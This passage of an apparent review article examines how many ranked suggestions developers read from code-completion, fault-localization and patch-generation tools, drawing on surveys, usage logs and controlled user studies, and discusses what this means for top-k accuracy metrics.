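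The slides conclude that tools should aim for the top five patches, while the paper recommends between five and ten and tests tools on their top ten. Ten is a reasonable maximum for the cutoff because 89% of respondents would read no more than ten patches, though only 22% would read as far as the tenth.

The question is also ambiguous. It asks when people would lose faith in the technique, which could happen over several bugs. A developer might give up on one bug after two bad patches, try the tool again the next day, and abandon it only after ten bad patches in total. That developer could reasonably answer "two" or "ten". If many respondents counted patches across several bugs, their answers overstate how many they would read for a single bug.

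When the researchers asked an open question about how people would like to work with a repair tool, eight of the 103 participants volunteered that they wanted several potential patches instead of one.

### A test of repair tools within those limits

Noller's team then checked whether repair tools of the time could satisfy these developers. They took 60 bugs that the projects' developers had fixed in a single place, from six open-source C projects, including the PHP and Python interpreters. They gave each of five tools one hour per bug, then read the top ten patches and accepted any that behaved the same as the original fix. Three of the tools don't rank their patches, so the team used the order in which those tools generated them.

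Four of the five tools can search for the faulty code on their own. When they did, Fix2Fit put a correct patch in its top ten for only two of the 60 bugs, Angelix for one, and Prophet and GenProg for none. When the researchers specified the exact line to change, the fifth tool, CPR, put a correct patch in its top ten for eight bugs, and none of the others did so for more than three.

Little of this was due to the cutoff. Most of the correct patches ranked so high that counting only the top five instead of the top ten would have barely changed the results. In one exception, Fix2Fit generated the correct patch for a bug in an image library but ranked it below tenth place. More often, the tools failed because they could not express the right change or ran out of time before reaching it.

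The test was strict in that it gave the repair tools less time than earlier studies, which had let them run for 10 to 24 hours, and kept every tool at its default settings to imitate a new user. Noller's team notes that tuning can improve the results considerably. All five tools also search for patches by older methods than today's language models, so their success rates in 2021 are little guide to how current tools perform. Developers may still be willing to read as many patches as the respondents said they would, but nobody has repeated the question with the better patches of 2026.

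### Lists of suspected faults

The oldest of the four surveys concerns fault localization, in which software ranks parts of a program by how likely they are to contain a bug. *Practitioners' expectations on automated fault localization* (Kochhar, Xia and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 386 practitioners from more than 30 countries. Researchers still cite it as evidence for a cutoff of five, but they cite different numbers.

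*On Usefulness of the Deep-Learning-Based Bug Localization Models to Practitioners* (Polisetty, Miranskyy and Bener, 2019) summarizes the answers as minimum criteria for success. About 91% of practitioners named the top five or better, and only about 17% would be satisfied with the top ten. *Can Automated Program Repair Refine Fault Localization?* (2019) reports that 73.58% of developers inspect only the top five.

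These numbers are consistent if the first two are cumulative, as in Noller's chart. In that case, 91% would accept a tool that puts the fault in the top five, and 17% would still accept one that only gets it into the top ten. The difference of 74% matches the third figure and would be the group whose limit is exactly five. The remaining 9% would want something better than the top five, and about 83% in total would not accept a tool that ranks the fault below fifth place. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it is hard to see how else all three figures could be right.

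The wording has shifted along with the numbers, much as it did for the claim that developers look at only one program. A survey about expectations can show what people would accept, but *Can Automated Program Repair Refine Fault Localization?* cites the 73.58% for what programmers usually inspect, which is a claim about behaviour. *Method Calls Frequency-Based Tie-Breaking Strategy For Software Fault Localization* (2021) is more careful, citing earlier studies for the finding that developers "think" five is acceptable and ten is the upper bound.

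Kochhar's survey covered the size of each item in the list, which the surveys on code suggestions left out. According to Polisetty and colleagues, about 52% of the practitioners wanted the tool to point to methods and about 26% wanted it to point to files. Five methods might fill two screens, but five files can run to thousands of lines, so "top five" means very different amounts of reading for the two groups.

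The other is how often the tool succeeds. It had to work half of the time to satisfy half of the practitioners, and 90% of the time to satisfy 90%. The number of suggestions developers say they would read probably depends on this as well. They have a reason to read to the fifth suggestion if most lists contain the right one, but will learn to stop looking if few do. About 44% of Ciniselli's respondents rated the accuracy of their recommender as high and about 50% as medium, and users of a worse tool might have said they would read fewer suggestions.

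### Users of current tools

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked users of language-model tools how many suggestions they would read. Recent surveys ask instead how carefully people read the code they get.

The answers vary widely. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, and 25.0% said that they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the figure for reading every line was 75%. Experience may explain part of the gap. In the 2026 survey, about one in ten people with up to seven years of experience said they read every line, compared with half of those with eight to fifteen years. The participants in the 2025 study were all experienced and held the code to high standards. The 2025 figure also counts people who read every line whether or not they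 did so before running the code.

Asking about thoroughness makes sense for tools that return one long answer per request, because developers have no list to read through, though they can ask again. Participants in the 2025 study accepted fewer than 44% of the generations they got from Cursor, an editor with a built-in language model. After rejecting one, they sometimes tried a different prompt and sometimes gave up. One participant spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then discarded all the changes and wrote the code without it.

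For these tools, the equivalent of Ciniselli's question would be how many times a developer would ask again before writing the code by hand. The answer would not translate directly into a value of k, because developers usually base a second prompt on what went wrong with the first. It would still be useful, because a benchmark that allows ten rounds of revision rests on an assumption about developers' patience, as a top-10 score does.

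### Why the answers are hard to compare

The four surveys differ both in what people had to look at and in what their answer meant:

| Item | What the answer measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | Satisfaction with its rank | 79% satisfied if it is in the top three |
| Code of unspecified length | Recommendations read to find the right one | 95% would read at most five |
| Suspected fault location | Minimum performance they would accept | About 83% would not go beyond the top five |
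| Patch | Patches reviewed before losing trust or interest | 71% would review at most five |

If effort alone determined how many suggestions developers say they would read, the number would be lower for patches than for code recommendations. Developers can check a suggested token at a glance, but to review a patch they must understand the surrounding code and the bug, and judge whether the change fixes it. Noller and colleagues give the example of a function that should copy a given number of characters but crashes when an array is too short. All three of its tests expect the answer 3, so a patch that always stops after three characters passes every test but is still wrong. A reviewer has to notice the 3 in the patch and work out why it is there.

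Yet 22% of Noller's respondents would review ten patches, while only 5% of Ciniselli's would read more than five recommendations. A likely reason is that a correct patch saves more time. Reading one more item saves time on average if the chance that it is correct, multiplied by the time it would save, exceeds the time it takes to read. At a 5% chance of being correct, an item that would save an hour of debugging justifies up to three minutes of reading, but one that would save two seconds of typing justifies only a tenth of a second. Most of Noller's respondents (82%) said they take two hours or less on average to fix a bug, and Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that completion saves 3.65 keystrokes per token.

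The difference could also come from the wording. In Ciniselli's question, respondents know there is a right answer to find, while Noller's is about how many patches would put them off. The respondents and items also differed, so nobody can tell how much each factor contributed.

The answer options may also have influenced the results. Noller's respondents could choose 1, 2, 5, 10, 50 or more than 50 patches, or write in another answer. Someone who would review three or four patches had no preset option and may well have chosen five. Five also looks modest on a scale that runs to fifty, though it would have been the maximum on a scale from one to five. Half of the respondents chose five, and some may have done so because it looked the most reasonable. The published figures from Kochhar's survey also fall at five and ten, which raises the same doubt. Ciniselli and colleagues mention no answer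 options for their question, but five is a round number that people may give when they mean "a few".

A better survey would show respondents real lists of suggestions, tell them how long each suggestion is and how likely the list is to contain a correct one, and let them enter any number for how many they would read. Varying the length and the likelihood between respondents would show how much each affects the answer.

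### Willingness and behaviour

Even a well-designed survey would record only how many suggestions developers expect to read. Saying they would read five patches is easy, but at work they have deadlines and their own ideas for a fix, so they may read fewer than they say. With completion menus, they may read more than they say, because they can take in several short names at once and may not count a glance as reading. Logs of completion menus do include choices from further down the list than most survey respondents said they would read.

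A single number also leaves out the order in which people read. Some evidence on this comes from fault localization, where Chris Parnin and Alessandro Orso watched developers use a ranked list in 2011. *Revisiting the Practical Use of Automated Software Fault Localization Techniques* (Ang, Perez and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment. The 34 participants looked for two bugs, an easy one in the game Tetris and a harder one in NanoXML, a program for reading XML files. For one or both tasks, they had a tool that ranked the program's statements from most to least suspicious, and the researchers logged which statements they visited.

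The participants jumped between entries instead of reading the list from the top. They skipped entries that looked irrelevant and searched for statements that would confirm a hunch. On average, they kept searching for another ten minutes after first encountering the faulty statement.

This contradicts two assumptions behind a top-k cutoff: that developers read from the top and that they recognise the right answer when they see it. It also makes it unclear what developers mean when they say how many suggestions they would read. A developer who looks at only the 1st, 4th and 12th suggestions could truthfully say three, but an evaluator who then set k = 3 would treat the 12th as unread.

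Parnin and Orso found no support for their hypothesis that the rank of the faulty statement affects how well people debug with a tool that lists suspect statements, though 34 participants in four groups may be too few to detect a moderate effect. The result may also apply only to lists of statements, which are hard to interpret without the surrounding code. An entry in a completion menu is easier to judge on its own, so developers may well read those menus closer to in order.

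## How far developers read in recorded use

Editors can log which entry a developer picks from a completion menu, its position in the menu and how many seconds the choice took. These logs don't depend on developers' memories or predictions of their own behaviour. Jin and Servant (2018), in *The Hidden Cost of Code Completion*, analysed a public collection of such logs from IntelliSense, the completion menu in Microsoft's Visual Studio editor. They suspected that long menus waste developers' time, because a developer might read many entries before finding the right one, or give up without finding it.

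The median menu had four entries, and the most common length was one (about 20% of menus). However, about 16% of menus had 250 entries, the most that IntelliSense listed. The mean was 50.37 entries, about 40 of which came from these long menus. The other menus averaged about 12. At least half of all menus had no fifth entry, so for them top-5 accuracy measures only whether the needed name is in the menu at all.

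Jin and Servant plotted the median position of the entry developers chose for each menu length. The median was low for short menus and rose fairly steadily with length, reaching about 15 for menus of 250 entries. Roughly half of the choices from the longest menus were therefore in fifteenth place or further down, far beyond the limit of five that nearly all of Ciniselli's respondents gave.

When menus were longer, developers also took longer to choose, though the increase was not very steep, and were more likely to choose nothing. Jin and Servant conclude that long menus have a hidden drawback.

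### What the chosen position leaves out

A median position of 15 does not necessarily contradict a limit of five, because the two numbers may measure different things. An entry in these menus is usually a single name, and a developer can scan fifteen names in the time it takes to read a few lines of code. A developer who scans that many names every day could still refuse to read more than five suggested functions.

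Typing can also filter out the entries above a low-ranked one. If the log records an entry's place in the unfiltered menu, a developer who typed "get" and then chose the fifteenth entry may have read only one or two names. The modest increase in time fits this explanation, since reading a long menu entry by entry should take much longer than reading a short one.

The choices cluster near the top. If developers had picked entries at random from a menu of 250, the median position would have been about 125. IntelliSense may tend to place the right name high. Or developers who need the 200th entry may type the name themselves instead of using the menu, in which case the log contains no position for them.

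Menus without a choice are hard to interpret because IntelliSense opens by itself. Jin and Servant acknowledge that developers will ignore many of these menus, and they give more weight to the upward trend with menu length. But that trend could also have another cause. A menu is probably longest when the developer has typed least, which is also when they are most likely to be in the middle of typing a name they already know. The researchers had also heard that some developers open IntelliSense just to learn what a library offers, and these developers may read a great deal without choosing anything.

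The analysis of positions leaves out menus from which developers chose nothing. It also leaves out menus with several selections, which Jin and Servant could not explain. If the log counted each entry a developer highlighted with the arrow keys as a selection, the menus with several selections would be the clearest record of developers reading down a list.

Even a perfect log of choices would not show how far developers read, because their choices depend on both their patience and the quality of the ranking. For example, two groups of developers might each see 200 menus. The first group reads every menu to the end, but half of the menus don't contain the name they need. The second group's menus always contain the name, but most of the developers stop after the first entry.

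| Position of the needed name | Group 1: menus | Group 1: share who read this far | Group 1: choices | Group 2: menus | Group 2: share who read this far | Group 2: choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 80 | 100% | 80 | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| 2nd | 16 | 100% | 16 | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| 3rd | 4 | 100% | 4 | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Not in the menu | 100 | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The logs are identical, with 80, 16 and 4 choices from the first, second and third places and 100 menus without a choice. An evaluator with only the logs could not tell whether to improve the ranking or the coverage of the menu. The second group's tool would have a top-3 accuracy of 100%, but its users find what they need only half the time.

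To separate the two causes, a researcher has to change the order of the list independently of what the developer needs. If a tool moves the needed name from first to third place on a random half of requests, the drop in how often developers choose it shows how many don't read as far as third place.

### Debugging from a ranked list

Parnin and Orso, in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), made a change of this kind in their experiment with the Tetris and NanoXML bugs. The participants were Georgia Tech graduate students, some with years of industry experience, and each had 30 minutes per bug. In Tetris (2,403 lines), a square block rose when the player rotated it. NanoXML (4,408 lines) stopped with an error about mismatched tags.

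A plugin for the Eclipse editor displayed a list of the program's statements, ranked by suspiciousness based on which tests ran each statement and which of those tests failed. Each row showed the statement, its file, line number and score, and clicking a row opened the code at that line.

In the main experiment, 24 participants used the list for one bug and ordinary debugging tools for the other. Parnin and Orso had usable click records for 22 of them. On 37% of moves, the participant jumped more than one position, and these jumps skipped ten positions on average. Participants reversed direction 10.3 times on average, with a range from 1 to 36. Those who fixed neither bug mostly went through the statements one by one instead, perhaps because they had no theory of the bug to guide them.

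These figures count clicks, and participants could read a row without clicking on it. Someone who read ten rows in order and clicked only on the eleventh would appear in the log as having jumped, so the jumps alone don't prove that people read out of order. The frequent reversals are better evidence, and so are the questionnaires, in which many participants described searching the list to confirm a hunch.

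If developers read in order, an evaluator can treat rank as a measure of effort, so that a fault in 20th place takes twice as much work to find as one in tenth. This no longer holds if developers search by meaning. They may easily find a fault in 20th place if the bug concerns rotation and the statement contains the word "rotation", but miss one in fourth place because nothing about it looks relevant. For NanoXML, Parnin and Orso found that filtering the list by a word such as "colon" or "prefix" would have put the faulty statement among the first five results. Typing letters into a completion menu likewise lets the developer's own knowledge partly replace the tool's ranking.

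To test the effect of rank directly, the researchers gave another ten students both bugs and the ranked list for each, and split the students into two groups. One group saw the original rankings. For the other group, the researchers moved the fault down in the Tetris list and up in the NanoXML list.

| Bug | Original rank of the fault | Mean time | Changed rank of the fault | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
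| Tetris | 7th | 10 min 12 s | 35th | 12 min 36 s |
| NanoXML | 83rd | 15 min 12 s | 16th | 18 min 30 s |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and for NanoXML the group with the better ranking was slower. Four of the participants whose Tetris fault had dropped to 35th place compensated for the lower rank by visiting another statement, now ranked third, in the same function as the bug. The list helped them by leading them to the right function, a benefit that a score based on the rank of the exact faulty line would not capture.

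With only ten participants, the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. It also never put the fault in the top five, so a developer who read only five entries would have missed it at 7th, 16th, 35th and 83rd place. The result is therefore compatible with a strict limit of five. To test that limit, the researchers would have had to compare, say, third place with eighth.

Parnin and Orso conclude that programmers will return to ordinary debugging if the first few statements don't look promising, and several participants reported abandoning the NanoXML list after too many false leads. They therefore recommend that researchers report absolute rank instead of rank as a percentage of the program. For example, the 83rd of NanoXML's 4,408 lines is within the top 2%, but that ranking was of little use to participants. The study is evidence that developers don't read the list in order, and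 weaker evidence that they stop after a few entries.

Of the ten participants in the main experiment who clicked on the faulty statement, only one stopped using the list at that point. The other nine kept searching for the further ten minutes, on average, mentioned earlier. Some may not have recognised the fault, while others may have been looking for context to help them fix it. These participants spent on average 61% of their time inspecting statements after they had seen the faulty one, so an evaluation that counts the task as finished when the developer reaches the right entry would leave out most of the work.

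The list measurably helped only some participants. Tetris took 12 minutes 42 seconds on average with the list and 14 minutes 14 seconds without it, but the difference was not significant. Among the ten students who fixed both bugs, those with the list were significantly faster at Tetris, taking 8 minutes 51 seconds compared with 14 minutes 28 seconds. But the researchers formed this subgroup after seeing the results, so the finding needs confirmation.

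### Choosing among fourteen snippets

Unlike an entry in a list of suspicious statements, each code suggestion is a possible answer that a developer can insert. Xu, Vasilescu and Neubig (2021) studied a list of such suggestions in *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language*. Their plugin for the Python editor PyCharm took a request in English, such as "reverse a list x", and displayed fourteen snippets. The first seven came from a neural network that generated code, and the other seven from answers on the programming site Stack Overflow.

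The researchers picked seven of each as a compromise between variety and scrolling, and did not test other lengths. In their experience, the most relevant snippets were usually in the top three.

The 31 participants worked on Python tasks that ranged from sorting numbers to training a machine-learning model. They inserted a snippet after 397 requests, and about 56% of those snippets came from Stack Overflow. The generated snippets were always listed first, so more than half of the choices were from eighth place or lower. This is the best evidence that people will look past the first five suggestions when the suggestions are snippets, some of them several lines long.

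Participants may have read fewer than eight suggestions, though. The display put generated code above a separate list of Stack Overflow answers, and participants could learn that the second list began halfway down. Someone who wanted a Stack Overflow answer could skip the generated code and take the first or second snippet in the lower half. If the best snippets were usually in the top three of each half, a participant could find most of them by reading only those six.

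The display also listed the generated snippets first, so Xu and colleagues checked whether participants had chosen them merely for their position. Of 173 different requests answered with a generated snippet, only six had exactly the same code among the Stack Overflow results, so position seldom decided between two identical snippets. Participants may still have taken a generated snippet without noticing a different but better one further down.

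In a smaller review of six requests, the researchers examined all 84 snippets on offer and found only one case in which the participant could arguably have picked a more relevant one. This suggests that participants were not simply taking the first snippet that looked usable, although six requests are very few. The review also covered only requests that ended in a choice. Participants who inserted nothing might have read all fourteen snippets or stopped at the second.

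### Several suggestions from Copilot

GitHub Copilot normally shows one suggestion in grey text, but the version that Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) studied in *Grounded Copilot* could also open a separate pane with up to ten. The researchers watched 20 programmers, 15 of them from academia, think aloud as they each used Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes. All of them had been shown the pane in a short training task.

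The programmers looked at more suggestions when they were unsure how to proceed and wanted to see options. When they knew what to write next, they used Copilot to type faster and quickly accepted or dismissed the grey text. The paper lists 14 of the 20 participants as tending to open the pane for exploratory work, and three of them preferred it to grey text in all cases. The same person could therefore read one suggestion for a familiar line of code and several for an unfamiliar library a few minutes later, so an average over both situations would describe neither very well.

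Participants also used the pane in ways other than reading down the list until they found a correct suggestion. One, unsure how to use Python's socket library for network connections, looked through several suggestions, saw that they all called the same method, and then accepted the first suggestion in the grey text. A log of choices would record that acceptance but not that the participant had read other suggestions to check it. The extra suggestions were useful to this participant because they agreed with one another, and top-k accuracy doesn't reward agreement.

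Five participants often took only the interesting parts of suggestions in the pane. One of them, who had forgotten how to declare a hash map in Java, copied only the line that did it. Another combined parts of several suggestions, which leaves no single chosen position to record. An evaluator might not count any of those suggestions as correct.

Five participants complained that the separate pane of suggestions added to their mental load, including three whom the paper also lists as using it when exploring. One spent a long time trying to work out how the suggestions differed and wished the tool would highlight the differences. Ten suggestions that vary only in small details may be quicker to read than ten unrelated ones, but they can be harder to choose between.

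*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) describes LEAP, a tool that shows five code suggestions in a panel. A preview button inserts a suggestion into the program, and the editor can then display the values the code computes as it runs. In the paper's example, the user quickly skims all five suggestions before previewing one. The example is a composite, but the researchers observed each step in at least some participants.

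Some people will therefore skim five whole suggestions when a tool shows them side by side. LEAP doesn't offer a sixth, so we can't tell from it whether they would have skimmed one. LEAP also separates skimming from closer reading, which a single count of suggestions would combine. A user may skim five but study only the one or two they preview.

### The advantage of being first

People may favour the first suggestion for reasons other than its quality. Barke and colleagues saw signs of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. One participant believed that Copilot ranked its suggestions and that the top one must therefore be closest to what they wanted. Another studied the first suggestion closely and skimmed the rest. If the first had a detail wrong, this participant looked for a similar one that got it right.

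The first suggestion determines what such a reader looks for in the others. The reader may easily spot a correct fourth suggestion if it resembles the first, but easily overlook it if it takes a different approach. Top-4 accuracy would count both as successes.

Copilot Arena provides much more data on position. It is a VS Code extension that shows two suggestions from different models, one above the other. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, used it to compare ten models. A developer accepts the upper suggestion with tab or the lower one with shift and tab, and each acceptance counts as a vote for the model that wrote it. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes.

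The researchers randomised which model appeared on top. This keeps a preference for the upper position from favouring any one model, but it doesn't remove the preference. The paper's main text doesn't report the size of this preference, but it would be simple to calculate because the extension logs which model was on top. With a random order and no position effect, the upper suggestion should win half of the votes.

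The excess over one half would also give a rough estimate of how many voters never looked at the second suggestion. Suppose a share *a* of voters accept the upper suggestion without looking at the lower one, while the rest choose on merit and so pick the upper one half of the time. The upper suggestion then wins a share of

a + (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a)/2.

If it won 60% of the votes, for example, *a* would be 20%. This estimate would be too high if some users read both and pressed tab only because it is the easier key.

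Chi and colleagues instead take timing as a sign that users considered both suggestions, since the median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared. That is plausible for short suggestions, but by default a suggestion could run to 20 lines, and a user could easily spend seven seconds reading one that long. Votes for the lower suggestion are stronger evidence, since a user who casts one has presumably at least glanced at it.

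The votes also cover only a small and unusual part of the extension's use. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions. If that figure counts each suggestion separately, there were about 2.25 million pairs, and users voted on roughly one pair in 200. The extension generates suggestions automatically when the user pauses for half a second, and users voted less often when the suggestions were slow to arrive. When users did not vote, they may have read both suggestions, read one, or kept typing.

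### When the tool shows one suggestion

A log can't record a developer reading more suggestions than the tool displays. Copilot Arena shows at most two per request, LEAP five, and Copilot's pane ten. Ordinary grey text shows one unless the developer asks for alternatives. When only one suggestion is shown, every acceptance has to be of the first, so we can't infer from the log whether the same developers would read five suggestions if the tool listed them or still read only one.

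In *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), Javahar, Budhrani and colleagues came close to measuring how often developers ask for alternatives when using CodeWhisperer, an Amazon tool that suggests code in the editor. The researchers first recorded the screens of ten students using the tool and listed the actions they saw. The list includes cycling through code suggestions and suggested comments, so at least some of the students evidently looked beyond the first suggestion.

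The team then built a plugin to log the actions of ten more students automatically. It recorded text that appeared or disappeared, copying and pasting, and switches to and from the file, but not which suggestions were on the screen. A student who cycled through four suggestions and accepted the last would look the same in the log as one who accepted the first.

In Javahar and colleagues' logs, students accepted suggestions more often after they had begun to write a line than on an empty line. The ratio was about three to one in the first pair of tasks (497 against 174), four to one in the second (562 against 130) and seven to one in the third (1,122 against 159). The exact ratios are uncertain because the plugin inferred which text came from CodeWhisperer, and because one student's figures are identical for the second and third pairs, which looks like a copying error.

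Typing more of a line gives the tool more context, and a new suggestion can then replace the old one. A student who ignores a suggestion, types three more letters and accepts the next has seen two suggestions, one at a time. Reading depth in grey text may therefore be greater than one even for developers who never press "next". Top-k accuracy still wouldn't describe it well, because the second suggestion is based on more typed text than the first.

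The display also affects how much developers use suggestions. Henley's *Exploring 50 user interfaces for AI code suggestions* summarises a project that tested 19 designs in Visual Studio with 61 developers and then released two. Developers originally had to click a lightbulb icon to see a suggestion. With a design that showed new code directly in the file as grey text, use rose to 3.5 times its earlier level. With another, which showed changes to a single line in place, accepted suggestions rose by 176% and the number of users by 29%, so each user accepted about twice as many on average.

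In a log from the lightbulb version, developers would have seemed to have little interest in the tool's proposals, when part of the problem was the extra click. The "next" control for grey text also requires an extra action. Developers who never use it may be satisfied with the first suggestion, may expect the others to be no better, or may not know that others exist. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could show a random half of users a short list instead of a single grey suggestion, and record every suggestion shown as well as the one they accept.

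## Recognising a correct suggestion and the cost of reading wrong ones

A correct suggestion near the top of a list helps only if the developer accepts it and rejects any wrong ones above it. Most of Parnin and Orso's participants who clicked on the faulty statement kept searching, so reaching the right entry may not be enough. In several other experiments, the researchers knew which suggestions were correct, so they could check how often people recognised them.

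### Choosing one function out of five

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) gave three short Python tasks to 15 programmers, a mix of Microsoft staff and doctoral students. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list. Each task came with five suggestions: four faulty programs written by GPT-3.5 and one correct program. Participants could run the code but not edit it. They had up to 15 minutes to say whether any suggestion was correct and, if so, which.

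Each participant used a different assistant for each task. One showed all five suggestions in random order. The other two used a workflow called TiCoder (not to be confused with the 2026 paper *TICoder*), in which participants answered questions about the intended behaviour before seeing any code. In one version, they saw two generated tests and said whether each should pass. In the other, they saw only the tests' inputs and supplied the outputs. Software then removed the suggestions that contradicted their answers, which left three or four if the answers were right.

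| Assistant | Correct choices | Mean time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five suggestions, no tests | 40% | 328 s | 45 |
| Judge two tests, then choose | 84% | 284 s | 28 |
| Supply two outputs, then choose | 64% | 254 s | 30 |

Without tests, top-5 accuracy was 100% by design, but participants chose correctly only 40% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Some participants ran only the suggestions that looked right to them, and others wrote tests that failed to expose the bug. Time spent on a task barely correlated with success (r = 0.016).

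Judging tests raised the success rate significantly. Supplying outputs gave a smaller gain that could be due to chance. Part of the improvement came from having fewer suggestions to choose from, but a random choice among three or four would be right only 25% to 33% of the time.

The tests also introduced a new source of error. Everyone who was shown the claim that 0 is the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6] correctly accepted it. But half of those who had to supply the answer themselves said 3, and the software then removed the correct program from their list.

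### Patches that all pass the tests

Running the tests doesn't help a developer choose between patches that all pass them. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) studied this situation with 12 MIT doctoral students, each with at least four years of programming experience. The students had to fix one bug in an image library and another in PHP's string comparison. Six received five generated patches for each bug, exactly one of which was correct. The other six received only the location of the faulty line.

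The group with patches submitted about as many correct fixes as the group without them and was no faster. Seven of its 12 submissions were supplied patches used unchanged, one was a modified patch and four were the students' own work. The students who chose a supplied patch overwhelmingly chose a wrong one.

The correct patch was second in the list for one bug and third for the other, so top-3 accuracy was 100%. For the PHP bug, the correct patch disabled a whole branch of the code. Students spent only about 3% of their time on patches that made such large changes, apparently because these looked unlikely to be right. They knew that every patch might be wrong but didn't know that one was correct, which may have discouraged them from reading further.

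Six people per group is too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the patches, but other experiments also suggest that wrong patches do harm. *Program Repair* (2022) reports that participants spent more time identifying incorrect patches but were still easily misled. *Show Me Why It's Correct* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Eladawy's group in which a plausible but wrong patch lowered the success rate by 65% compared with debugging without a patch.

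### Too sceptical or too trusting

Readers can reject correct code or accept faulty code, and the balance between these errors varies. In *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (2024), Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci asked 72 master's students to label patches for seven security vulnerabilities as correct, partially correct or wrong. All the patches had passed their tests. According to the paper's summary chart, students recognised 43.33% of the wrong patches and 24.32% of the correct ones. Papotti et al. conclude that wrong patches are easier to identify.

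The paper's counts for individual patches add up to different figures, 67% and 22%. They also show that students labelled 56% of the correct patches as wrong. So the students were better at spotting wrong patches largely because they called most patches wrong. When they called a patch correct, they were right only 39% of the time (113 of 289 judgements).

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found the opposite tendency. Their 86 participants judged assertions, lines of code that check a property of a function's result, such as whether a returned list is sorted. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-English explanations did not help overall, and poor ones made participants more confident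 than no explanation did.

| Items judged | Correct items called correct | Wrong items called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Security patches | 22% | 10% |
| Assertions | 74% | 51% |

The students may have been more sceptical because they had just been trained to find vulnerabilities, or because only seven of their 34 patches were correct, compared with half of the assertions. They also had little security experience, so professional reviewers might do better.

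Top-3 accuracy counts a correct suggestion in third place as a full success, even if the reader never accepts it. Suppose the two suggestions above it are wrong, and a reader judges each in turn and takes the first that seems correct. With the error rates for assertions, the reader rejects both wrong suggestions and accepts the correct one with probability 0.49 × 0.49 × 0.74, or about 18%. The rates for patches give 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.22, also about 18%. With assertions, the reader usually accepts a wrong suggestion before reaching the correct one, while with patches the reader usually reaches the correct one and rejects it.

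Real readers don't always take the first suggestion that seems correct. Papotti's students also had to adopt one patch per vulnerability, and chose the first in the list 104 times and the second 143 times. The researchers' model predicts that they would have chosen the first about 132 times and the second about 111 times if they had taken the first patch that looked correct. Many students therefore seem to have compared several patches before choosing.

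Students also adopted patches more often after seeing them labelled as coming from a specialised security tool, even when the label was false. In the group with true labels, 17 choices changed from a correct patch to a wrong one.

### How much time checking takes

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measured how much time programmers spend checking suggestions in ordinary use of GitHub Copilot. They recorded 21 programmers on tasks that took about 12 minutes on average. Each programmer then watched their recording and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. Checking suggestions took up 22.4% of the session, more than any other activity, including writing new code (14.05%).

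Participants saw about 49 suggestions per session, so checking took a little over three seconds per suggestion on average, including many suggestions they ignored while typing. When they accepted a suggestion intending to check it later, the mean checking time was 3.25 seconds if measured only up to acceptance, but 15.21 seconds with later checks included. The medians were 1.99 and 6.48 seconds.

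An acceptance in a log therefore doesn't always mean the developer judged the code correct. Some participants accepted suggestions to see them with syntax colouring, or to find out what Copilot would write next. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted without checking, compared with 18% of those they checked first. Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring how much accepted code remains after, say, ten minutes.

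The study used the Copilot of August 2022, so its timings may not apply to current tools, which often return far more code at once. Developers still commonly check generated code. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% of respondents said they always or often verify it, and more relied on manual review (78.1%) than on automated tests (46.0%). But in the survey for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 99.1% of respondents had at least once accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who said they read more carefully reported this less often.

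### Failed code that still saves work

The evidence so far suggests that a score at k overstates what developers gain. It can also understate the gain, because code that fails its tests may still be a useful start. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) asked 49 professional programmers to rate generated solutions to HumanEval problems. They excluded three participants for poor-quality answers, which left ratings for 290 solutions.

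Of the 77 solutions that passed their tests, programmers rated 75 as at least somewhat useful. They gave the same rating to 90 of the 213 that failed (42%). One failed solution, meant to count even and odd digits, could be fixed by adding a call to take the absolute value. Pass@1 on this set would be 27%, but programmers rated 57% of the solutions as at least somewhat useful.

The ratings probably exaggerate the value of failed code. Programmers saw a correct solution beside the generated one, so they could see how small the repair was, whereas a developer at work has to find the mistake first. The researchers also deliberately included many problems on which test results and similarity to the reference solution disagreed, so 42% is not an estimate for HumanEval as a whole.

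Still, wrong patches sometimes help people fix real bugs. In *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid*, Liang, Ji and colleagues had students fix four Java bugs with or without a list of candidate patches, ten students per condition.

| Bug | Patches offered | Correct patches among them | Fixed without patches | Fixed with patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 4 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | 48 | 1 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
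| 3 | 8 | 0 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 4 | 24 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

More students fixed the third bug with the patches than without them, even though any score based on correct patches would be 0 for that bug. Those patches contained part of the right code, including a library method that students needed. The wrong patches for the second bug pointed to the wrong places, and those for the fourth contained meaningless code. With ten students per cell, some of these differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that the value of a wrong patch depends on its contents.

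### When to stop reading

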